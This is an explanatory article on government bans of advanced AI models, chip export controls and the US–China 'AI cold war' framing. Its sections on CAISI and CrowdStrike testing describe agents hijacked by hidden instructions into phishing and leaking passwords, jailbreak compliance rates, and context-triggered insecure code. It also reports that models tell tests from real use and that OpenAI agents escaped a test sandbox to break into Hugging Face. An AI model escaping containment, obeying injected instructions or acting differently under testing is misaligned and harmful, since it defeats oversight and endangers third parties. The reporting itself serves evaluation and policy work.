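# Bans on advanced AI models and the prospect of an AI cold war between the United States and China

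## What a ban on an AI model is, and what "AI cold war" means

A ban on an AI model is a government rule that forbids a group of people from using or accessing the model, or from building one like it. Such rules have multiplied since 2025. Governments mostly justify them on national security grounds, and many arise from the rivalry between the United States and China, which together build nearly all the strongest systems. Commentators often call this rivalry an "AI cold war".

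The disputes centre on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A model that counted as one in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term is now ambiguous because in September 2026 President Trump renamed artificial intelligence as a whole "Super Intelligence" and urged other countries to follow, as The Jakarta Post's *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026) recounts. Beijing said that it respected the change but gave no sign of adopting it. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, has adopted the new name, and its *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) applies it to the makers of today's Chinese language models.

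### Open-weight and hosted models

An advanced AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets in training and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, so the effect of a ban depends a good deal on who has copies.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The provider can refuse customers from a given country, filter and record their requests, and withdraw the model altogether. This control made it possible to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models of the American company Anthropic, in June 2026. Some users get around a country block by using resold accounts or disguising their location, but they too lose access once the provider turns the model off.

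Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on how to govern such models, says they have "no undo button". Their safeguards are also weaker, because users who can alter the weights can train the model not to refuse requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks developers to test for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before release. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against taking that as proof of safety.

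Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, designed its next flagship with roughly 3 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At one byte per parameter, just holding such a model in memory would take nearly forty of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Those who run models of that size are mostly companies and cloud providers, which a government can find, fine and refuse contracts. It has no such leverage over people who run a small open-weight model on a laptop.

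Many Chinese models are available both as a hosted service and as published weights. DeepSeek, a company from Hangzhou, runs a chat service on its own servers and also publishes the weights of the underlying models. Americans who use the app send text to China, but an American firm can run the weights on its own machines without sending anything there. A ban on the app would leave the weights available.

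### What a ban can forbid

Bans on **use** are the most common, and they differ in who they apply to. Australia's February 2025 order to remove DeepSeek from government devices applied to officials. Procurement rules can put the same duty on contractors. A few measures apply to everyone. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. A general ban is much harder to enforce for open-weight models, though the idea has supporters. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites an Axios report that parts of the Trump administration had tried to introduce de facto bans on foreign open models. According to that report, the Chinese model Kimi K3 revived the effort in July 2026.

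Bans on **access** keep a country's own models away from foreigners. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models to most countries. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply.

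Bans on **development** forbid anyone to build a model above a certain level. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. These bans remain proposals. Their drafters have to define the level by something an inspector could measure, such as the compute (processing power) used in training, and specify what happens if another country does not join.

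### Export controls, licences and the Entity List

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item or technology to foreign places or persons without a government licence. Officials may grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its authority also covers some dealings inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export, known as a deemed export.

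Chinese developers had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for certain data centres that provide large amounts of such computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do so must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, VOA reports, and BIS will decide case by case.

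Trading controlled items with a foreign organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List requires a licence. An article from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai calls the listing of Huawei, the telecommunications company, the emblematic case of American pressure on Chinese high technology. Listing restricts what an organisation can buy, but does not by itself stop Americans from using what it makes. Americans could still download Zhipu's weights after the department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025. In the autumn of 2026 there was talk of listing Chinese open-weight developers for copying American models, but Washington had not done so by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a blog post.

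American export law generally doesn't cover technology that its owner has already published, including model weights that anyone can download. It also governs what leaves the country, so a government that wants to keep a foreign model out needs other tools, such as procurement rules, privacy law, or powers over foreign technology in domestic networks. The Commerce Department used powers of this last kind in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky.

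### The security reasons governments give

Six reasons recur, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One worry is that data may reach a foreign state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work, so the authorities could obtain text that users send to a server in China. This worry concerns hosted models and mostly does not apply when a firm runs the weights itself.

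Hidden or biased behaviour, by contrast, is built into the model's weights. A model may give slanted answers about Taiwan, which testers can measure by asking. It may also contain a backdoor, such as a tendency to write insecure code when a particular phrase appears. Testing is much less reassuring for backdoors, because the tester would have to come upon the phrase. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models in general now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

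Governments also fear that a model will help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also cite companies' own security analyses, which identify state-associated groups among those using AI for cyber operations. This reason for a ban applies to American and Chinese models alike, and more strongly to whichever are more capable.

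Relying on a rival's technology is a danger that develops more slowly. If a country's firms build on another country's models, the supplier may cut off access or change the terms in a crisis. The historian Niall Ferguson told the Brazilian outlet NeoFeed that Chinese models are cheap, but that a country that adopts them joins China's AI empire. European advocates of "digital sovereignty" have similar worries about American suppliers.

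Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways their operators did not intend and cannot correct. The Jakarta Post describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Singapore Consensus lists loss of control among its concerns, partly because developers now use AI to automate much of their safety and oversight work.

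The last reason for a ban is loss of the lead, the time by which the rival's best models trail a country's own. The American lead over China is a matter of months by the usual measures. The White House's AI Action Plan makes it a national security imperative to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a passage that Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes and attacks. A government can invoke this reason against a model that has no fault, just because the model is good and the rival has it.

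### Who speaks of an AI cold war

George Orwell used "cold war" in 1945 for a "peace that is no peace" between powers whose weapons make open war too dangerous. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by Yujia He and Richard Heeks, traces the term "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired. The paper reviews 62 academic publications, as well as major policy documents, and distinguishes "AI cold war" from milder terms such as "AI competition". It argues that speaking of a cold war presents the other state as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures.

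Ferguson is the best-known historian to use the Cold War label for the present. In a World Economic Forum interview at Davos in January 2026, he dated a second Cold War from about 2018. He calls it a cold war because there are only two superpowers in technology and their ideologies clearly differ. He thinks AI makes this contest in some ways more dangerous and less predictable than the one with the Soviet Union. He calls the comparison a rough approximation, because the United States trades far more with China than it ever did with the Soviet Union.

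Arne Westad, a historian at Yale, says he wrote his book *The Coming Storm* out of sheer irritation with the comparison to the Cold War. In the Stimson Center podcast *Arne Westad* (2026), he argues that the world now has several great powers, that they all operate within one market economy, and that ideology does not drive their actions as it did after 1945. He finds a closer match in the years before 1914, with the United States in Britain's place and China in imperial Germany's. That comparison is not reassuring, since the period ended in a world war. Westad and Ferguson differ mainly over how many powers count. Ferguson counts two because he is looking at technology, while Westad looks at the wider balance of power, in which India and Russia matter a great deal.

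Other critics object more to how the term is used than to its accuracy. He and Heeks found some writers who suspect technology companies of promoting it to escape regulation and win public money, and others who think it exaggerates China's strength. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) repeats the first charge. Part of the second objection is out of date. One work they cite counted 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, and the academic literature they reviewed stops in 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Beijing rejects talk of a new cold war as a smear, while accusing Washington of a "cold war mentality".

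### Five tests

The phrase "AI cold war" is more useful if evidence could show that it doesn't apply. Five features of the American–Soviet contest are specific enough to look for in the current one between the United States and China.

**Blocs with separate technology.** Separate blocs exist if other countries and companies can no longer buy chips, cloud services and models from both sides and combine them. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that works on supply chains for chips and minerals, and China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization. Membership in either matters less than whether it prevents members from dealing with the other side. *Are the US and China entering an AI Cold War?* (Combs, 2026) reports a warning from the head of the software firm Dataiku that companies could be caught between the two sides. It also matters whether China's own chips can replace American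 ones. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* finds that Chinese policymakers have good reason to aim for complete self-reliance.

**Denial of key inputs.** In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep arms, nuclear materials and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc, and soon from China. It had no treaty. Members agreed unanimously on common lists and enforced them through national licences until they dissolved CoCom in 1994. For AI, the key inputs are chips, the machines that make them, rented computing power and the outputs of stronger models. The effect of denying them can in principle be measured. For example, Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power,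 according to a person cited by The Business Times.

**Fear of a decisive advantage.** A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the other side could neither resist nor catch up. Strategy documents, budgets and official speeches can show whether governments fear one, but not whether the fear is justified. He and Heeks recall that American officials based policy during the Cold War on a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that later proved fictional.

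An AI cold war requires a risk of escalation, meaning a plausible path from competition over technology to the use of force. Ferguson compares Taiwan, which China claims and which makes most of the world's advanced chips, with Cuba in 1962. Westad also counts Taiwan among the flashpoints. Another podcast with him, CSIS's *The Growing Risk of Great Power War*, identifies rapid technological change and weak crisis communication as factors that raise the danger. Threats, sabotage and the condition of emergency channels between the two governments would all be evidence of this risk.

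A cold war can exist with or without agreed rules of restraint. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect it, with no veto to protect violators from punishment. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto, and the plan lapsed. The two governments later agreed on some rules, including a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963 and limits on missiles in 1972. The questions about the US-China talks on AI in 2026 are whether they produced any commitment that binds both governments, and whether either could detect a breach by the other.

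## DeepSeek and the bans on government devices

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. The company published the weights and offered the model free in a chat app, which topped Apple's US download chart within a week. R1 came close to the best American models on several tests, and DeepSeek reported training costs far below theirs. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking access to DeepSeek the next day, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Other governments followed within days.

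| Measure | Date | Legal basis | Who must comply | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Order under EU data-protection law | DeepSeek | Appears to remain in force |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Cybersecurity rules for public bodies | Agencies, public schools, state firms, critical infrastructure | Appears to remain in force |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework | Federal departments and agencies | Appears to remain in force |
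| South Korea | February 2025 | Ministries' own security rules; advice from the privacy regulator | Ministry staff; DeepSeek | Downloads resumed in April 2025; ministry blocks appear to remain |
| US states, including Texas, New York and Virginia | From 31 January 2025 | Governors' orders and state policies | State employees | Appear to remain in force |
| US civilian agencies | 24 July 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Civilian executive agencies | In force |
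| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | February 2025 | Bill in Congress | Federal agencies | Not law |
| Senator Hawley's bill | January 2025 | Bill in Congress | American people and companies | Not law |

### The first bans

Before issuing its order, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. But the EU's data-protection regulation covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it is based. The authority issued the order at once, mainly because DeepSeek had not answered its questions. It had not yet shown that anyone had misused the data.

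South Korea's privacy regulator went further and investigated the app itself. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in mid-February on the regulator's advice. In April the regulator reported that the app had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. It had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, rewrote its privacy policy and returned to the app stores on 28 April. Korean ministries had separately blocked the service on their own computers, and the app's return did not affect those blocks.

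American agencies acted one at a time. In March 2025 the Commerce Department told staff not to download or open any DeepSeek application or website, SC Media's *DeepSeek prohibited across US Commerce Department bureaus* reports. That wording covers the app, but it less clearly covers running the published weights on a department server. In December 2025 Congress restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' systems, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*.

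### The federal order and the bills

On 24 July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The 2018 supply-chain act allows the secretary to issue such an order after a council of federal agencies reviews a risky supplier and recommends excluding it. The order also covers other companies' products built using "DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). It may therefore apply to an American software firm that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers.

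Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception, on grounds such as harm to a critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides each request, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the public learned of the order only on 19 October. By then, the 60 days had been over for almost four weeks. Military and intelligence systems fall under other authorities. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

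Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025, modelling it on the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices. The bill would require the White House budget office to write rules for removing DeepSeek's app and any successor, with exceptions for national security, law enforcement and security research. The DHS order already goes further for civilian agencies, because it also covers products built on DeepSeek's weights. The bill would last longer if enacted, though, because only Congress could repeal it, while a future secretary could withdraw the order.

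Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, proposed a much broader bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research with Chinese institutions or invest in Chinese AI companies. The maximum penalties are 20 years in prison and $1 million for an individual, and $100 million for a company. The bill does not name DeepSeek, but downloading a Chinese model's weights could count as an import, so a student who downloads them might face these penalties.

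In November 2026 two House committees recommended extending the federal restrictions on DeepSeek to all Chinese-developed models. The extended restrictions would bar these models from government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, Yeni Şafak reports. Congress has not enacted the recommendations. The committees had spent seven months examining three American companies that use Chinese models, and did not establish that this use had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of them.

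### The app and the weights

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on China, makes the two most common charges against DeepSeek: that the app "siphons data back" to China, and that the model covertly censors information as Chinese law requires. The data charge concerns the hosted service, while the censorship charge concerns both the service and the model's weights.

DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it stores users' data in China. DHS argued that Chinese authorities could obtain what federal employees type, and that this text, combined with public data, might yield useful intelligence. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* points out that nobody has publicly established that DeepSeek transferred American government data. The Korean inquiry confirmed that prompts travelled to a Chinese company, but did not establish whether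 any intelligence service read them. The possibility is probably reason enough for a government office to ban DeepSeek, because the office cannot inspect a server in China and can easily use something else.

DHS has been cautious about American services too. In May 2025 it barred its staff from the commercial versions of ChatGPT and Claude and directed them to an internal tool, DHSChat, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security cuts off access to ChatGPT and other commercial AI*. DHSChat uses commercial language-model technology in a secure environment. DeepSeek's weights could run in such an environment without sending anything to China, but the 2026 order would forbid that as well. The risk to data therefore justifies banning the app but not the weights.

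DHS needed a different reason to ban the weights. It warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and cited research on DeepSeek's iPhone app. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes that the security firm NowSecure had found serious flaws in that app, including data sent without encryption. But flaws in an app are not evidence that the weights are unsafe. DHS also warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, which is a better argument because a model may do that wherever it runs.

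DeepSeek censors both its app and its R1 model. In early 2025 users watched the app begin an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and then delete it. The filter that deleted the answer is separate from the model, so people who ran R1 themselves avoided it. They still often got answers that were evasive or repeated the Chinese government's position, because DeepSeek had trained the model to give them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions openly and published the result. A skilled team can therefore reduce the slant, but it remains for anyone who uses the original weights. It matters a good deal to an analyst summarising documents about Taiwan, but rarely to someone sorting invoices.

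### CAISI's tests of 2025

The main evidence about the models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results apply to the models and not the app.

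One set of tests covered the hijacking of agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and files to carry out a task. The tests measured how often an agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a message instead of following the user's. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed these hidden instructions 12 times as often on average as agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated workplace, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. This result is the most relevant to a government, since an agency's agent would read mail from strangers every day.

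CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, and the American reference models with 8%. The danger here comes from users who intend harm, few of whom use federal computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports of an attack on several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the intruder used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from government devices would not stop such an attack.

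According to iHLS, the testers measured political slant by asking 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading official narratives as the American models. In a later test with more questions, Moonshot's model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when CAISI questioned it in Chinese but only 7% in English. DeepSeek's R1-0528 agreed about as often as Kimi in Chinese and more often in English.

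The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. The American model GPT-5-mini also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

### CrowdStrike's test of insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a study of whether political content in a prompt affects the code R1 writes. Its researchers ran the full model themselves, so no filter in the app could affect the results. They gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied background details such as who the program was for and where they were based. Including repetitions, they sent more than 30,000 prompts and used an automated judge to check the code for security flaws.

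When prompts contained no sensitive details, 19% of R1's programs had serious flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location has no bearing on how to write such a program safely. When the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community group, R1 produced one that let strangers see data about the group's members. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, sometimes after planning the full program in its reasoning. The Western models in the study hardly ever refused such requests.

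CrowdStrike's finding comes closer to showing a security defect in the weights than anything in the DHS order. Its researchers suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese content rules, and that the model had learned to link certain words with negative behaviour in general. They did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the defect. The finding rests on one company's study of one model, which DeepSeek has since replaced. Still, ordinary tests of coding skill would have missed the problem because they rarely mention Tibet.

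### What changed in 2026

By the spring of 2026 the finding on price no longer held. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek's new V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it judged similar enough in ability and price for a comparison. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input but less for output and for text the model had already processed. V4 Pro still trailed the American frontier, by about eight months on CAISI's measure. The evaluation did not cover hijacking or censorship.

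The security results had also changed by July 2026, when CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a new open-weight model from Zhipu, or Z.ai. For each situation, the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and hid it in emails, calendar entries or documents. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The testers then used software that searches for new attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

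GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, where the purpose was stated less plainly. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. So the large gaps of 2025 apply to particular DeepSeek models and no longer to Chinese models in general.

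AI models have meanwhile become better at cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined the American testers, CAISI, for the next study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine and scored how far a model got towards a complete attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and the two Chinese models in none. In a simulated break-in at a company, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

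Two months later the gap looked smaller. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had held back from general release in the spring. The House Homeland Security Committee relies on this report when it rejects the view that Chinese models are safely six months behind. The report warrants some caution because the developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

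### Objections and Chinese replies

Most of these tests come from the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the result because it administers the export controls on China. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The political questions could reveal a slant towards Beijing but not one towards Washington. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the testers probably have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap between the two countries, while the testers' results show a widening one. Outsiders cannot repeat the hijacking test because its contents are private, which also keeps developers from training their models to pass it.

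There are reasons to trust the numbers more than the speeches. CAISI committed to its capability benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. It also published findings that were awkward for Washington, including V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. A British institute also put its name to the Kimi K3 results, though Britain is an American ally.

American models fail some of the same tests. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. R1 complied with all of them, but Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model like R1, complied with 26%. In the same month CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, reported on attempts to hijack agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most effective known attack worked 11% of the time, and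 attacks designed for that model worked 81%. A good score against old attacks is therefore only limited evidence that a model, including GLM-5.2, is secure.

Part of the difference in refusals comes from open weights. Closed models usually have extra filters on the provider's servers, and in the 2026 safeguard tests CAISI left these on for the American models. It ran the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloads them would. The tests fairly compare what users get, but they don't separate the effect of the models from that of the filters. Users can also train away the refusals of any open-weight model, Chinese or American. They don't want to remove a model's protection against hijacking, however. A government worried about hijacked agents could set a standard and test models from every country against it.

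Weak refusals can help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, GLM-5.2 helped contain the attack, while the safeguards of leading American models hindered the defensive work, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*.

DeepSeek has said little about the bans, but it has addressed safety concerns in part. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers rated the safety of R1 itself as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and wrote that the filters around their hosted service improve it. If so, the version that best resists misuse is the hosted one, which sends data to China. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a statement in which DeepSeek denies deliberately training its base model on OpenAI's outputs.

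In February 2025, after the first bans, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the governments that had imposed them of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. He said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This assurance does not address the main worry about the app, because China's intelligence law makes it legal for the state to demand a company's help.

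## Limits on chips and on copying American models

The bans on DeepSeek govern what officials may use, but the United States also tries to limit what Chinese developers can build. Export controls restrict the chips they can buy and, since November 2026, the computing power they can rent. American developers, with growing support from the federal government, also try to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

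### Sales of the H200

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits. Other controls cover what China needs to make such chips itself. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes podcasts on AI, notes that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

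Finished chips have become easier for Chinese companies to buy, at least on paper. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing each application for such sales instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. A chipmaker may ship to China no more than half of what it ships to American customers, a third party in the United States must test the chips, and chips that enter the country on their way to China incur a 25% tariff. Buyers must show that they screen for violations of the export rules.

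The Commerce Department showed Nvidia a draft of the conditions, and Nvidia collected edits from two of those buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The department says that agencies normally discuss conditions with applicants. The screening also failed to stop a Chinese university with close ties to the military from obtaining H200s in October 2026, even though the university was on an American export blacklist.

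By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that the two makers had asked to sell. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), which gives these figures, notes that an approval is not a completed sale. Three days after that count, Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that no H200s had reached the approved buyers. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

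Sales then picked up for a few months. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why. Both governments had already limited the trade. Washington had approved only about a quarter of the chips in the applications counted in May, and Beijing had kept out many of the approved chips to protect its own chipmakers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

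### Smuggling and renting

Chinese developers have other ways to get American computing power. *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, an article on the Romanian site Ziare, reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China. In another scheme, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Some purchases are legal but defeat the purpose of the rules. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese firms bought over a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards that fall just under the limits, and used them for AI.

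Enforcement by other countries can matter a lot. After Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's own supply of AI chips, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting them. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Part of that trade may have moved elsewhere, so the drop doesn't show how much computing power China lost.

Renting chips has been the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours. A developer can send its training data to servers abroad, train a model there and bring back the finished weights. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried the data on hard drives, 15 to a suitcase, because sending it over the internet might have taken months. Larger companies have longer-term arrangements. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and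 Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle.

This was possible because the export rules covered goods, software and technology. BIS had advised companies that a provider of computing power ships none of these to its customer, so the service fell outside the rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes this advice and explains how BIS departed from it in the autumn.

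### The rental rule of November 2026

BIS announced the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule treats Macau, Russia, Iran and several other countries the same way.

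The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". Each chip's score is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to about 750 of them, as The Business Times reports. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a figure of about 330 because it counts a more advanced chip. Both amounts are small for a developer of large models. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, to train the base model of R1. A company cannot avoid the rule by splitting its work among several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that pool their resources.

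The rule also covers chips already in data centres. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs permission, even if it bought the chips lawfully for another purpose. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that access through an intermediary counts. An exporter must identify a data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. One exception allows computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, as online shops do.

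A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates and that the rule formally repealed the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, including its control on model weights. Separately, BIS put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in late November. The Singapore cloud company was under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China.

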